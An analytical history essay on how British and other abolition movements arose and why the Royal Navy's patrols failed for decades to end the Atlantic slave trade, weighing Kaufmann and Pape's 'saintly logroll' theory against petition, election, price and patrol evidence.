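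Slave resistance does not explain how the British movement began. Morgan finds no slave rebellions in the British West Indies in the 1780s, when the movement took hold. The Dutch probably faced more determined resistance than any other colonial power, including a huge revolt in 1763 in Berbice, on the South American coast. Yet they never developed a strong abolitionist movement. Abolitionists in London also had some influence on slaves in the British colonies. In 1791 a Jamaican resident reported that slaves had met to drink the health of "King Wilberforce", meaning William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament.

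Africans also resisted the trade before captives reached the Americas. Some kingdoms refused to sell slaves, usually for limited periods, and captives rebelled on about one voyage in ten. Slave traders spent heavily on security and avoided the parts of the coast where revolts were most common. This resistance made slaving more expensive, but it did not stop the trade from growing.

### France and Spanish America

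French abolition owed a great deal to the rebels in Saint-Domingue and very little to Britain. In 1793, French officials there freed the slaves to win their support in the war, and Kaufmann and Pape date French abolition to that year. The French National Convention outlawed slavery in all French colonies in February 1794.

France abolished slavery by decree in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves had an army and defeated his forces, but slavery lasted until 1848 in the colonies that France kept. This is good evidence for the value of several centres, because a single government was able to reverse its own decree, and abolition survived only where someone else could defend it.

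Kaufmann and Pape see France mainly as an example of how foreign allies can damage a cause. British abolitionists had been keen to emulate a French society, the Amis des Noirs, and Clarkson visited France in 1789. As the Revolution became more violent, these links became an embarrassment. A pamphlet in late 1792 accused Clarkson and Wilberforce of being Jacobins, the most radical of the French revolutionaries. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the British movement took more than ten years to recover. Their figures for the size of the trade and Britain's share of it imply that British ships carried about 40,000 captives a year in the 1790s, or around 400,000 over ten years.

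It is hard to know how much the abolitionists' French connections contributed to the delay. War and the fear of revolution made conservatives oppose every kind of reform, and Kaufmann and Pape say abolition suffered less than electoral or religious reform. Parliament would probably have stalled for several years even if Clarkson had never gone to Paris. The French Revolution also helped to end slavery for nearly half a million people in Saint-Domingue, which must be weighed against any delay it caused in Britain. Britain already had a mass movement by 1792, so the damage France did to it has no bearing on how it started.

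The new republics of Spanish America also count against the view that everyone followed Britain. Revolutionary governments in Caracas, Santiago and Buenos Aires banned slave imports between 1810 and 1812. Chile freed its slaves in 1823, Central America in 1824 and Mexico in 1829 (with an exception for Texas), all before Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force can't be right about these countries, because Britain had not yet set an example of emancipation.

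Haiti had more influence here. In 1816 its president, Alexandre Pétion, gave arms and ships to Simón Bolívar, who was fighting Spain in South America, and asked him to free the slaves in return. British influence on the import bans is harder to rule out. The new governments wanted British trade and recognition, and in the 1820s several of them signed treaties with Britain that included promises to oppose the slave trade. They all imported far fewer slaves than Cuba or Brazil, so their bans did little to reduce the total trade.

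### Rivalry for moral credit

The quarrel of the 1770s suggests that countries may take up a moral cause partly to make a rival look worse. A review of Richard Huzzey's *Freedom Burning* in the New Left Review applies this idea to 1807. It claims that Parliament knew Congress was likely to end slave imports the following year and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit.

This is plausible, because the American constitution had for twenty years set 1808 as the earliest date for a ban. But the reviewer states the claim in one sentence, without evidence. Parliament can't have been reacting to the American law itself, since Kaufmann and Pape place its decision in February 1807, before Congress had finished voting. They explain that decision by British politics and the course of the war with France, and give the Americans no part in it. A minister's letter or speech that mentioned the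 Americans would make the claim much stronger. For now it is a reasonable guess about a motive that may have had a small effect.

There is better evidence that rivalry with France mattered. According to Kaufmann and Pape, Napoleon's restoration of slavery made abolition, which had looked like a dangerous French experiment, look like a sign of Britain's moral superiority. Morgan adds that Britons felt sympathy for Toussaint Louverture, the Haitian leader who died in a French prison in 1803. France's earlier abolition of slavery had therefore hurt the British movement, so rivalry seems to help a cause when the rival opposes it, but not when the rival adopts it first.

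Britain had the same effect on France in the 1840s. The quarrel over naval searches led many French people to see antislavery as a British project. French abolitionists took money and organisational help from Britain, but they were under great pressure to keep their distance from British groups and could not admit that France was behind England. One of their last arguments was that France should free its slaves before Britain could stir them to revolt in a future war. The *New Left Review* article notes that the French government of the 1830s and 1840s was already fairly effective against the slave trade, and that British high-handedness alienated it. France freed its slaves in 1848, after a revolution in Paris, and Kaufmann and Pape conclude that British pressure had little to do with it.

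## The case that divisions inside Britain did the work

Counting the countries that turned against the slave trade may be misleading, because Britain itself was divided. It had rival churches, rival newspapers and two aristocratic parties, and after 1832 it had an electorate that neither party could take for granted. On this view, abolition depended on groups that could organise without the government's permission. These groups never came close to a majority of voters, but they won when politicians with other priorities found it useful to give way to them.

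Kaufmann and Pape are the main source for this argument as well as for the case that one power was enough. They argue that Britain was willing to pay for its campaign because of the balance of power at home. Without that balance, they think, the abolitionists almost certainly could not have got the state to act.

### How a saintly logroll works

In ordinary logrolling, two groups of politicians trade votes for each other's favourite bills. People committed to a moral cause are bad partners for this, because they won't compromise on the cause and they disagree with each other about everything else, so they have no block of votes to offer. Kaufmann and Pape call the deal such people can get a "saintly logroll", after "the Saints", originally a mocking name for the abolitionists in Parliament. A ruling faction adopts the Saints' programme and accepts its costs in return for legitimacy, or for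 the votes of people who care about the cause.

The process starts with a minority willing to make almost any sacrifice. Kaufmann and Pape think people make heavy sacrifices for foreigners only if they believe their own society is corrupt. Someone who thinks his country is just will want to keep it strong, and some British conservatives opposed abolition for that reason while agreeing that slavery was wrong. The Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, had less to protect. The law made them pay tithes to the Church and marry in its chapels, and it barred them from the universities. The Church also owned two slave plantations in Barbados, and its colonial clergy condoned planters' attacks on Dissenting missionaries. Many Dissenters therefore saw slavery, the Church and aristocratic rule as parts of one evil. The Duke of Wellington, a former Tory prime minister on the opposing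 side, saw the same connection and predicted in 1833 that the Dissenters would not stop until they had destroyed the Church and freed the slaves.

The minority also needs two elites that distrust each other. In the 1790s the Whigs and the more liberal Tories could have agreed on moderate reforms and ignored everyone else. The war with France prevented this, because Whigs thought the Tories wanted to destroy English liberties and Tories thought the Whigs sympathised with the enemy. Both parties looked for support outside Parliament, where abolition was popular. It helped that either party could adopt the cause. Kaufmann and Pape contrast this with the American anti-abortion movement, which is also large and committed but belongs to one side of politics. A saintly logroll would form there only if Democrats preferred a deal with that movement to a deal with moderate Republicans.

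Finally, this explanation depends on abolition being easier to concede than the other proposed reforms. Parliamentary reform threatened the hundreds of seats that aristocratic families controlled, and conservatives expected it to lead to more demands. George III would not accept political rights for Catholics, and that issue brought down governments in 1801 and 1807. Abolition hurt planters and some merchants, but most of its effects were overseas.

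### From the first petitions to 1807

Before 1806, William Wilberforce could count on about thirty of the more than 550 members of the Commons, and a handful of bishops in the Lords. The planters and slave merchants had somewhere between twenty and thirty-six committed supporters. Either side could win over almost everyone else.

Petitions let the public put pressure on these members. *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (2020) stresses that every British subject had the right to petition, including the great majority who could not vote. French campaigners had no equivalent at first. In 1789, when the Commons was already receiving many petitions against the slave trade, the French National Assembly was only just taking over the king's exclusive right to receive petitions.

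| Campaign | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 | probably over 60,000 |
| 1791–92 | 519 | about 390,000 |
| 1814 | not given | 750,000 |
| 1833 | 5,020 | nearly 1.5 million |

*Main petition campaigns against the slave trade and slavery; figures from Kaufmann and Pape.*

The petition signatures of 1791–92 equalled almost a fifth of Britain's adult men, and people at the time pointed out that fewer had voted for the sitting Parliament. The Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. Divisions within the state gave abolitionists more ways to influence policy, but also gave their opponents more places to stop a bill. The home secretary, Henry Dundas, had argued for gradualism, and his reputation is still in dispute. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, quotes a plaque text agreed in 2020 that blames him for the enslavement of more than half a million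 Africans. The number is about right, since fifteen years at some 40,000 captives a year comes to 600,000. But blaming Dundas for all of it assumes that the Lords would have passed a stronger measure than the one they shelved.

The reaction against the French Revolution then nearly ended the movement. During the war with France, the government arrested the leaders of reform societies, opened mail, banned meetings of more than fifty people and widened the definition of treason. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) describes periods of "reversal and decay" that temporarily destroyed the cause, and the years after 1792 fit that description. Abolition bills failed six times between 1795 and 1805. William Pitt, the prime minister for most of this time, let Wilberforce introduce them and voted for them, but never made abolition government policy.

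The government did not suppress religious bodies, however, and these supplied nearly all of the movement's money and organisation. Kaufmann and Pape say that Whig opposition and Pitt's own reluctance to stretch the law too far limited the repression. The abolitionists therefore survived partly because the government that was suppressing their allies showed restraint. If it had closed chapels as well as political clubs, it might have ended the campaign for a generation.

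By 1806 the fear of revolution had receded, while years of repression had made it more urgent for Britain's rulers to show that they listened to the public. Pitt died in January 1806, and a Whig-dominated coalition took office under Lord Grenville. It was the first government determined to pass abolition, and it did so in two steps. It fell over the Catholic question a few weeks after the second step.

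Kaufmann and Pape present this as a concession by a Tory elite that wanted to repair its legitimacy, which is only partly convincing. Conservatives did have to consent, because they dominated the Lords, but the government that pushed the bill through was mostly Whig, and the Whigs already favoured abolition. That government took office because a prime minister had died. The theory's account of timing is also hard to test. According to Kaufmann and Pape, abolition failed before 1793 because the rulers felt too secure, and then failed until 1805 because they were too frightened. If too little or too much fear can block a reform, the theory could fit almost any date.

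The evidence is better for Kaufmann and Pape's claim that the cause could attract both parties. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* examines the port of Plymouth, where surviving records name 45 men who asked the mayor to call anti-slavery meetings in 1814, 1826 and 1828. They included Anglicans and Quakers, and some later took opposite sides over rights for Catholics. In the 1830 election, Plymouth's abolitionists divided evenly between the campaign committees of a hard-line Tory, a moderate Tory and a Whig. Almost half of the 1814 group sat on the town's governing body. Dissenters were important in Plymouth, but the movement there was much closer to the establishment than their account suggests.

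Huzzey also shows why the totals in the table need careful interpretation. The 750,000 signatures of 1814 were a record, but they supported the least demanding request the movement ever made. The petitioners wanted the government to press for the end of the French slave trade in the peace negotiations after Napoleon's first defeat. Even Caribbean slave owners could support that, since it would restrain a competitor. One of the Plymouth men who called for the 1814 meeting later spoke in favour of a sugar trade with Jamaica and sent a ship there.

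### The Jamaican revolt and emancipation

Abolitionists had expected planters to treat slaves better once they could no longer buy replacements. The planters did not, and in 1823 the movement began to campaign for emancipation. It made little progress until the Tories' hold on power weakened. In 1829 Wellington granted Catholics political rights to prevent an uprising in Ireland, which lost him the support of many in his own party. A depression and bad harvests followed, then riots, and then two years of struggle over parliamentary reform.

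In the middle of that struggle, on 25 December 1831, enslaved workers in Jamaica went on strike, and the strike became a revolt. Age of Revolutions' *Revolutionary Jamaica* (2017) estimates that between 20,000 and 60,000 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people joined the rebellion. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* reports that the militia and the army killed around 500 people, and that the rebels damaged about a tenth of the sugar estates. The rebels were British subjects in practice if not in rights, and they formed an independent centre of opposition inside the empire because they had not needed anyone in London to tell them that slavery was wrong.

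Historians disagree about how much the revolt mattered. Age of Revolutions claims that enslaved people won emancipation in the colonies, and that abolitionism in Britain served mainly as effective propaganda. Zoellner (2020), in *Jamaica on Fire*, calls the revolt the tipping point. The Economic History Society also says the revolt led Parliament to vote for emancipation, to prevent more disorder. A more moderate passage from Zoellner's book, quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Slavery's End*, says the revolt hastened forces already at work.

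The moderate view fits the dates best. Abolitionists had made emancipation a major issue in the elections of 1830 and 1831, and had run another mass petition campaign, before the revolt in Jamaica began. The revolt may well explain why Parliament acted in 1833 rather than several years later.

Much of the revolt's effect on British opinion came through the churches. Planters blamed the missionaries, and their militias burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Haigh (2020) traces the story through the British press and returned missionaries' speaking campaigns, and concludes that it helped evangelicals play a significant part in the final push for emancipation. British Dissenters were now hearing that slave owners had attacked ministers of their own denominations, an audience the rebels of Dutch Berbice had lacked in 1763.

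Dissenters were also about to become much more powerful. The Reform Act of 1832 still left six out of seven men without a vote, but it enfranchised many in the urban middle class, where Dissenters were concentrated. The three largest Dissenting denominations made up only about 6 percent of the adult population in the mid-1830s, but Dissenters as a whole made up an estimated 21 percent of the electorate. Where historians can identify their votes in 1830 and 1832, Dissenters favoured the Whigs by margins from 70–30 to 97–3. During the 1832 election, an anti-slavery journal printed a national list of candidates who had pledged to support emancipation and candidates it considered "irredeemable". Between 140 and 200 of the pledged candidates won.

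Even so, the new Whig government hesitated. Ministers set a date for a bill only after Thomas Buxton, Wilberforce's successor in the Commons, threatened to bring in his own motion. In May 1833 abolitionists delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. A single petition carried the names of 179,000 women, according to The Liberator's *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England*.

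Some sympathisers thought the number of anti-slavery petitions was inflated. *Petitions to Parliament*, an article in the Unitarian magazine the *Monthly Repository*, observed that the petitions were very numerous but had few signatures each, and blamed "petition-manufacturing machinery" run by the Anti-Slavery Society and the Dissenters. The magazine had a point. The average petition had about 750 signatures in 1791–92 but about 300 in 1833. Dissenting congregations openly sponsored fewer than 5 percent of anti-slavery petitions before 1826 but 70 percent in 1830–31. The number of petitions is therefore a better measure of how well the chapels were organised than of how many people had changed their minds. Politicians worried about the next election may have found that organisation more alarming than the change in opinion.

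Parliament passed emancipation on terms that suited its own members. Most abolitionists opposed paying slave owners because they denied that anyone could own a person. Working-class radicals objected to their taxes going to rich planters. Parliament paid anyway, since it was still full of landowners who did not want a precedent for taking property without compensation.

The end of the transitional "apprenticeship" in 1838 fits the logroll model least well. Planters treated apprentices no better than slaves, and abolitionists told the public that it had paid £20 million and been cheated. In March 1838 the leaders of both parties opposed a motion to free the apprentices at once, but 215 of the 484 members who voted supported it. Another wave of meetings and petitions followed, and the government gave in. By then, ordinary members' fear of their constituents was enough to end apprenticeship,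 even though no faction among the leaders was looking for an ally or for moral credit.

### The vote of 1841

Dissenters kept this influence for decades because elections were close. Between 1835 and 1857, the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percent of the vote, which was less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. That comparison exaggerates their power a little, since most Dissenters would have voted Whig anyway and parties only had to worry about those who might switch or stay at home. But in a close election, a small number of these voters could change the result. Kaufmann and Pape rank this voting power above bureaucratic habit and national prestige as a reason the suppression campaign continued.

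Their best example is the fall of Lord Melbourne's Whig government in 1841. It proposed to lower the duties that shielded colonial sugar from slave-grown imports. The Conservatives under Robert Peel opposed the plan on anti-slavery grounds, and in May the Commons defeated the government by 317 votes to 281. Gaunt, in *Robert Peel, Speech in the House of Commons, May 18, 1841*, counts fifteen government supporters who voted with the Conservatives and eighteen who stayed away. If all 33 had voted with the government, it would have won by 314 to 302. It went on to lose a general election that summer.

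Kaufmann and Pape say that abolitionists brought the government down, but the rebels had mixed motives. The budget also changed the duties on corn and timber, and a speaker in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, noted that some members would vote against the sugar proposal because of those changes. He had also received a letter from the Manchester Anti-Slavery Society, which disagreed with the London society about sugar. Another member asked in Hansard why nobody objected to slave-grown cotton, coffee or tobacco. If just seven of the fifteen who crossed over had reasons unrelated to slavery, the government would have lost anyway.

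The Conservatives' sincerity was doubtful too. The Spectator's *Postscript* calls William Gladstone "the new Anti-Slavery advocate" and reports his answer to a taunt about deaths among the slaves on his father's estate in Demerara. Peel's speech was mostly about the government's deficit, and in 1844 The Spectator recalled his claim that he had never taken up the anti-slavery cry. This does little to weaken the logroll theory, which does not require politicians to be sincere. The opposition wanted to defeat a budget and chose to attack it over slavery, presumably because it expected the issue to win votes.

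### Why division was not enough

Many states had rival factions but abolished nothing, so division alone can't explain abolition. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, points out that merchants and industrialists in France, and later in Catalonia, sided firmly with slavery. British slave traders were also divided. For decades they argued in public about how to organise the African trade, and accused each other of corruption and abuses. But they all profited from the trade. Stamatov finds that no faction in these debates even mentioned the suffering of the captives, and that not one slave trader joined the abolitionists.

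Someone has to reject the practice and be able to press the others. Stamatov writes that many of the richest merchants among British Quakers accepted abolition only under intense pressure from a minority of religious reformers, who gradually took over the governing bodies of the Society of Friends. The reformers could do this because they depended less on the market. They were in a similar position to the Dissenters in national politics, who belonged to the society they wanted to change but owed little to the people who ran it.

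The United States had such a minority, and it still failed to end slavery peacefully. Americans had competing churches, parties and newspapers, and more men could vote than in Britain. Their abolitionists used the same methods. The Liberator, an American abolitionist newspaper, reported the British women's petition of 1833 and asked why New England could not match it. Kaufmann and Pape argue that no amount of campaigning could have overcome the constitution. Ending slavery required an amendment, which needed the consent of three-quarters of the states. By 1860 there were fifteen slave states, so outvoting them would have taken forty-five free ones. The division of power that had allowed Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to act early also gave the South a veto.

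American slaveholders were also far richer and more powerful than the West Indian planters, and they had the support of the southern churches. It took a war to defeat them. In Britain the planters had at most 56 dependable votes in the Commons in the mid-1820s, and no more than 19 by 1833. Most of the planters who mattered in British politics were absentee landlords living in England, and the colonies elected nobody to Parliament. If Jamaica had elected members of Parliament, as Virginia elected members of Congress, British abolitionists would have faced opposition much closer to what American abolitionists faced.

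## Why British naval supremacy did not stop the trade for forty years

Parliament could free the slaves in Jamaica without the planters' consent because Jamaica was British, but it had no such authority over a Spanish or Brazilian ship. The forty years after 1807 are therefore the hardest period to explain for anyone who thinks one power was enough. Britain had the strongest navy in the world and wanted to end the Atlantic slave trade. But Burroughs (2015) writes in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* that by the 1820s the trade was nearly as large as in its peak decades, the 1780s and 1790s.

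### Why the navy needed permission

The Royal Navy had no tradition of opposing the slave trade. Before 1807 it valued slave ships as a training ground for sailors, and naval members of the Commons voted against abolition. In October 1807 a frigate escorted the last British ships that could legally carry slaves from Africa.

During the Napoleonic Wars, the law allowed the British navy to seize enemy merchant ships, so its captains took French, Dutch and Spanish slave ships and treated the captives as contraband. They also detained American and Danish slave ships, claiming to act on behalf of those countries, which had banned the trade, but they had no legal authority to do so. A treaty of 1810 restricted Portuguese slave trading to Portugal's own territories, and the navy used it to stop Portuguese ships that could not prove they were sailing between Portuguese ports.

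Most of these powers ended with the war. Soon afterwards HMS *Queen Charlotte* seized a French slave ship, the *Louis*, and the navy lost the resulting court case. In peacetime a British warship could not search a foreign merchant ship, even one full of captives, unless the ship's own government had agreed. Britain therefore had to negotiate with every maritime state whose flag a slave trader might use.

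Britain's treaties with Portugal and Spain in 1817 and the Netherlands in 1818 created a right of mutual search, but a British captain who found captives on a Spanish ship still could not decide the case himself. He put some of his men aboard and sent the ship to a mixed commission court, usually in Sierra Leone, where British and Spanish judges ruled on the capture. The court could free the captives and confiscate the ship, but Wills (2012) points out in *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* that it could not punish the crew or the owners. A merchant who lost a ship could treat the loss as a business expense and send another.

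A naval captain who seized a suspected slave ship also took a financial risk. He earned prize money if the court condemned the ship, but he could be personally liable for the merchant's losses if it ruled the seizure illegal. This discouraged captains from acting in doubtful cases, and slave traders used false papers to create doubt.

Another large gap in the early treaties was that a court could condemn a ship only if it was carrying captives when captured. A patrol might find a ship waiting off the African coast with shackles, extra water casks and planks for a slave deck, but have to let it go and catch it again after captives had been forced aboard. Britain's remedy was the equipment clause, which made such fittings enough to condemn a ship. Wills dates the power to detain ships on this basis to an act of 1839, more than thirty years after abolition.

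### A ship with several flags

Slave traders adapted to each new treaty. Burroughs describes captains who carried several flags and sets of papers and chose between them according to their location and the law at the time. History Today's *The Survival of the Nefarious Slave Trade* describes ships setting out for Africa under the flag of a country that had not officially banned the trade.

Suppose a Spanish slave ship left Havana in 1830. On the way to Africa the captain could fly his own flag, because a British patrol could search the ship but could not seize it while it was empty. Once he had loaded captives, he risked seizure under the Spanish flag. If a warship approached, he could raise the French flag and show forged French papers, since France had not yet agreed to searches. After France agreed in 1831, he needed a different flag for the return voyage, and the American one was the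 obvious choice. Once the equipment rule allowed patrols to seize empty ships fitted out for slaving, he needed protection on the outward voyage too, and the American flag could provide it in both directions.

Closing one gap therefore did little good while another remained open. Kaufmann and Pape write that slave traders easily moved from flag to flag, so the trade continued almost unabated. A captain could change his papers to evade a treaty that British diplomats might have spent years negotiating.

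### What the patrols achieved

The West Africa Squadron's first commodore had six ships in 1818 to patrol about 2,000 miles of coast, and Wills puts the number below ten throughout the 1820s. Wills counts 27 by 1848, while Burroughs gives a peak of more than 36 ships and 4,000 men in the mid to late 1840s. Most of the ships were small, and naval historians generally agree that the squadron was poorly equipped. Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for much of the period, complained that the navy sent any "particularly old slow-going tub" to chase fast American clippers. Burroughs thinks he was exaggerating out of frustration with the Admiralty.

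Between 1808 and 1867 the navy intercepted more than 1,600 slave ships. Burroughs estimates that they carried about 160,000 captives, and Marginal Revolution gives 150,000. Wills estimates that naval patrols freed nearly 200,000 people, or 6.2 percent of the 3.2 million whom slave ships took from Africa between 1808 and 1863. Wills's figure may be higher partly because it includes other countries' patrols, since British ships freed about 90 percent of the captives whom navies recaptured. On any of these figures, patrols freed no more than one in ten captives.

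Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the trade averaged 525,000 people a decade from 1811 to 1850. The SlaveVoyages estimates are higher. The navy freed about 25,000 people a decade, if the lowest estimate of the total it freed is spread evenly over sixty years.

The number of people freed understates the navy's effect, though. Captured ships held about 100 captives on average, whereas a loaded slave ship usually carried several hundred, so many of the captured ships must have been empty. Capturing an empty ship could still save the people it would have carried, unless the owner quickly replaced it. Patrols also made the trade riskier and more expensive. Burroughs thinks they probably prevented hundreds of thousands of Africans from being taken across the Atlantic, although the number depends on how fast the trade would have grown without the patrols.

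Burroughs notes that the navy often caught the most slavers in periods when slave trading was also increasing. A rising number of captures therefore did not mean that the navy was making progress against the trade, since the proportion of voyages it stopped might not have changed.

Slave prices in Africa are a better guide to how much pressure the trade was under. If Britain's withdrawal had removed many buyers, or if patrols had made captives much harder to ship, African sellers should have had to accept lower prices. In *British Abolition and its Impact on Slave Prices Along the Atlantic Coast*, Lovejoy and Richardson (1995) challenged the view, widely held by historians, that prices fell substantially and permanently after 1807. They adjusted prices for changes in the value of the goods that traders bartered for slaves, and found a sharp fall between 1807 and 1820, but only in West Africa.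 Prices held steady in West Central Africa, which included the Portuguese colony of Angola. After 1820 they rose strongly in both regions, and between 1830 and 1850 they were generally close to their level at the height of the trade.

This conflicts with Eltis's account, in which prices on the African coast stayed low while they rose in the Americas. If Lovejoy and Richardson are right, an African seller in the 1840s could get about as much for a captive as when British merchants had been the main customers. The patrols still worked like a tax on the Atlantic crossing, which would normally lower the price in Africa and raise it in the Americas. But demand from planters in Cuba and Brazil had apparently grown enough that traders could cover the tax and still pay African sellers the old price.

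*The Long Campaign* (2025), by Gwee and Tan, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Gwee and Tan assembled new archival data on the patrols to study their growth, their effect on the trade, and whether enforcement at sea or falling demand in the Americas ended it. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, they found the patrols at best modestly successful. The large fall came when Brazil acted against its own slave imports in 1850. By then, nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags.

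Gwee and Tan's history of the patrols also makes it harder to blame the failure on neglect. The navy kept ships off West Africa during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, and sent steamships there when they were still advanced technology. A larger or faster squadron in the 1820s would surely have caught more slave ships, but the trade to Brazil and Cuba remained large even after the squadron had grown several times over.

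The patrols' effect is hard to measure precisely because the government had more reason to send ships when the trade was growing. A simple comparison of patrols and voyages could therefore make the patrols look useless even if the trade would have been larger without them. Still, the small share of captives freed and the recovery of African prices suggest the effect was limited.

Kaufmann and Pape claim that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the trade, but these findings show that captures at sea account for far less. If the claim is right, most of the reduction must have come from British pressure on other governments, which then closed their own ports. Eltis takes this view in a passage that Burroughs cites. The squadron may have limited the trade's growth, but Britain changed markets beyond its control only by imposing its will on other governments, especially those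 of Portugal and Brazil.

### How other states protected the trade

Slave traders needed a flag that kept British officers off their ships and a port where they could sell captives, and these could come from different countries. The United States imported few Africans after 1808, but its flag protected ships bound for Cuba and Brazil. Brazil signed a treaty with Britain in 1826, but in practice its ports stayed open to slave ships. Sullivan, in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade*, records that in 1845 Brazil declared the treaty had lapsed and closed the mixed commission court in Rio de Janeiro.

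| Flag | Treaty with Britain on searches | Protection that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1817 | Portugal did not fully abolish its slave trade until 1836 |
| Spain | 1817 and 1835 | Cuba did not enforce the ban on imports until 1867 |
| Brazil | 1826 | Brazil did not enforce its own ban until 1850 |
| France | 1831 | Britain could not search French ships before 1831, and had to suspend the agreement in 1845 |
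| United States | 1862 | Britain had no agreed right to search American ships before 1862 |

*Main dates from Wills and Kaufmann and Pape.*

The French dispute caused the most diplomatic trouble but probably did less to keep the trade going. French anger erupted in 1841, and by July 1845 the two governments had a joint commission looking for the best way to suppress the trade. Hansard records a motion that month to publish the names of the witnesses and their evidence on the value of mutual search. By then France had been enforcing abolition in its own colonies for about a decade, so losing the right to search French ships mattered less than it would have in the 1820s, when the French flag protected slave traders and France did much less to stop the trade.

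American resistance lasted longer and did more damage. Congress eventually made American laws against the slave trade the toughest in the world, yet American ships played a crucial part in the illegal trade to Cuba and Brazil. Americans had fought Britain in 1812 partly because the Royal Navy stopped their ships and took sailors off them, and few American politicians wanted to give the navy a new reason to come aboard. The United States instead sent its own warships under an 1842 treaty. According to Burroughs, the British squadron worked closely with another navy only once, under a brief agreement between British and American officers in 1840. Britain gained the right to search American ships in 1862, when Abraham Lincoln's government was at war with the slaveholding South. Wills calls this a significant blow to the trade.

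When France and the United States resisted British searches, they had already condemned the slave trade in law and were mainly defending their independence at sea. The right of search was mutual on paper, but Britain supplied nearly all of the patrols, so British officers would usually be searching other countries' ships. Wills adds that other maritime powers accused Britain of hypocrisy and believed it was using the navy to stop its rivals from profiting. Britain's naval supremacy therefore made its demands harder to accept, although a weaker country could not have patrolled the African coast.

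Britain used force more freely where the risk was smaller. It backed down over searches when France opposed them, but in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian waters and destroyed slave traders' property there. African rulers had even less protection. Burroughs cites research by the historian Robin Law suggesting that Britain's treaties in West Africa gave less weight to the sovereign rights of peoples whom Europeans considered uncivilised, and laid the groundwork for later colonial expansion. The navy also attacked barracoons, the coastal buildings where slave traders held captives before loading them onto ships.

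Even these attacks led to legal trouble. Sullivan's chronology records that Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, questioned the legality of an attack at Gallinas, on the West African coast, in a letter that became public by accident and set the campaign back. A slave trader named Buron sued the naval officer Joseph Denman for damages, and Denman won only in 1848. The navy attacked the Gallinas barracoons again the following year. The crew of a slave ship killed the British sailors guarding them aboard the captured *Felicidade*. An English court convicted the crew of murder, but they won on appeal.

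All this weakens the case that several independent centres were needed, at least as a general rule. Independence had allowed Pennsylvania's Quakers and the rebels of Saint-Domingue to act on beliefs that their rulers rejected, but it also allowed Brazil to keep buying slaves and the United States to keep British officers off its ships. One willing community may be enough to start a movement, but stopping a trade at sea required the agreement or submission of nearly every state that could shelter it, since slave traders might use the flag of any state that refused.

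How much protection a state gave slave traders depended on its size and position. Losing the Dutch flag hardly hindered traders who could use the Portuguese one. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried most of the captives taken from Africa between 1826 and 1850, so French and American resistance cannot directly explain most of the trade. Portugal's late abolition, the weak early treaties and Brazil's open ports mattered more, though the statistics may not show some voyages on which a ship used more than one flag.

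These facts don't show that a world under one government would have abolished the trade sooner. If Britain had controlled every Atlantic port in 1780, it would have done so as the leading slave trader. Its power over other countries began to help captives only after British policy changed.

### British demand for slave-grown sugar

British businesses also undermined Britain's campaign. From 1811 a British slave trader could face fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in 1814 Parliament banned loans to foreign slave merchants. But Burroughs thinks British involvement probably recovered as merchants found ways around the law. In 1838 the British consul in Rio de Janeiro told Palmerston that most new ventures there came from British enterprise and that all depended on slave labour. He named a mining company that bought slaves in the local market.

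Buying slave-grown sugar did more damage to the campaign against the trade because it was legal. In 1846, five years after a similar plan had helped bring down Melbourne's government, Parliament voted to phase out the lower duty on colonial sugar. This gave planters in Cuba and Brazil better access to one of their largest potential markets while the navy was trying to cut off their supply of enslaved labour.

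The change exposed a conflict among the people who supported suppression. Kaufmann and Pape write that free trade conflicted with anti-slavery, and that it was the only major dispute with the establishment in which the Dissenters, like the rest of the middle class, had a large economic stake. A Dissenter could want British warships to stop slave voyages and also want cheaper sugar for his family. The same divisions gave abolitionists and free traders, who were often the same people, influence over governments.

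But the sugar duties cannot explain why the patrols had failed. The trade was already very large before 1846, while the duties still favoured British colonies. Brazilian planters also wanted slaves to grow coffee, and the change to the sugar duties did not make coffee more profitable. The 1846 change gave planters another reason to buy captives and slave traders another reason to risk capture.

### The vote of 1850

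By the late 1840s many British politicians thought the patrols should end. William Hutt chaired a Commons committee on the slave trade whose members included William Gladstone. The committee adopted resolutions in 1848, and the following March it asked Palmerston whether the government had changed its policy as a result. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Evidence* record his answer: "No; none." The House of Lords' own inquiry, reported in *The African Slave Trade* (1850), set out to establish how well the existing methods had worked and whether anything could replace them.

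Critics argued that the patrols were making the trade crueller. In 1847 a speaker in Hansard said that Britain's treaties had made its evils much worse. Burroughs thinks this is possible, because driving out legal traders left the business to people willing to take greater risks and pack more captives into each ship. Captives on those ships may well have suffered more because of the navy. But the critics also had to consider how many more people slave traders would have taken if nobody had tried to stop them. By 1850 the patrols had largely cleared the trade from about two thousand miles of the African coast, and most of what remained had moved south of the equator.

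In 1850 Hutt moved that Britain end the patrols. Gladstone argued that repression had failed in every respect and had discouraged Brazil and other slaveholding countries from adopting more humane policies. Lord John Russell, the prime minister, replied that the motion would reverse a system that had won many triumphs for humanity. The Commons rejected the motion, and the patrols continued.

The vote did not follow party lines neatly. In a lecture for History Reclaimed, the naval historian Andrew Lambert says that the patrols split the Liberal Party in half. Party loyalty alone would not have divided the Liberals, so this fits Gwee and Tan's finding that ideology was the main influence on votes about ending the patrols.

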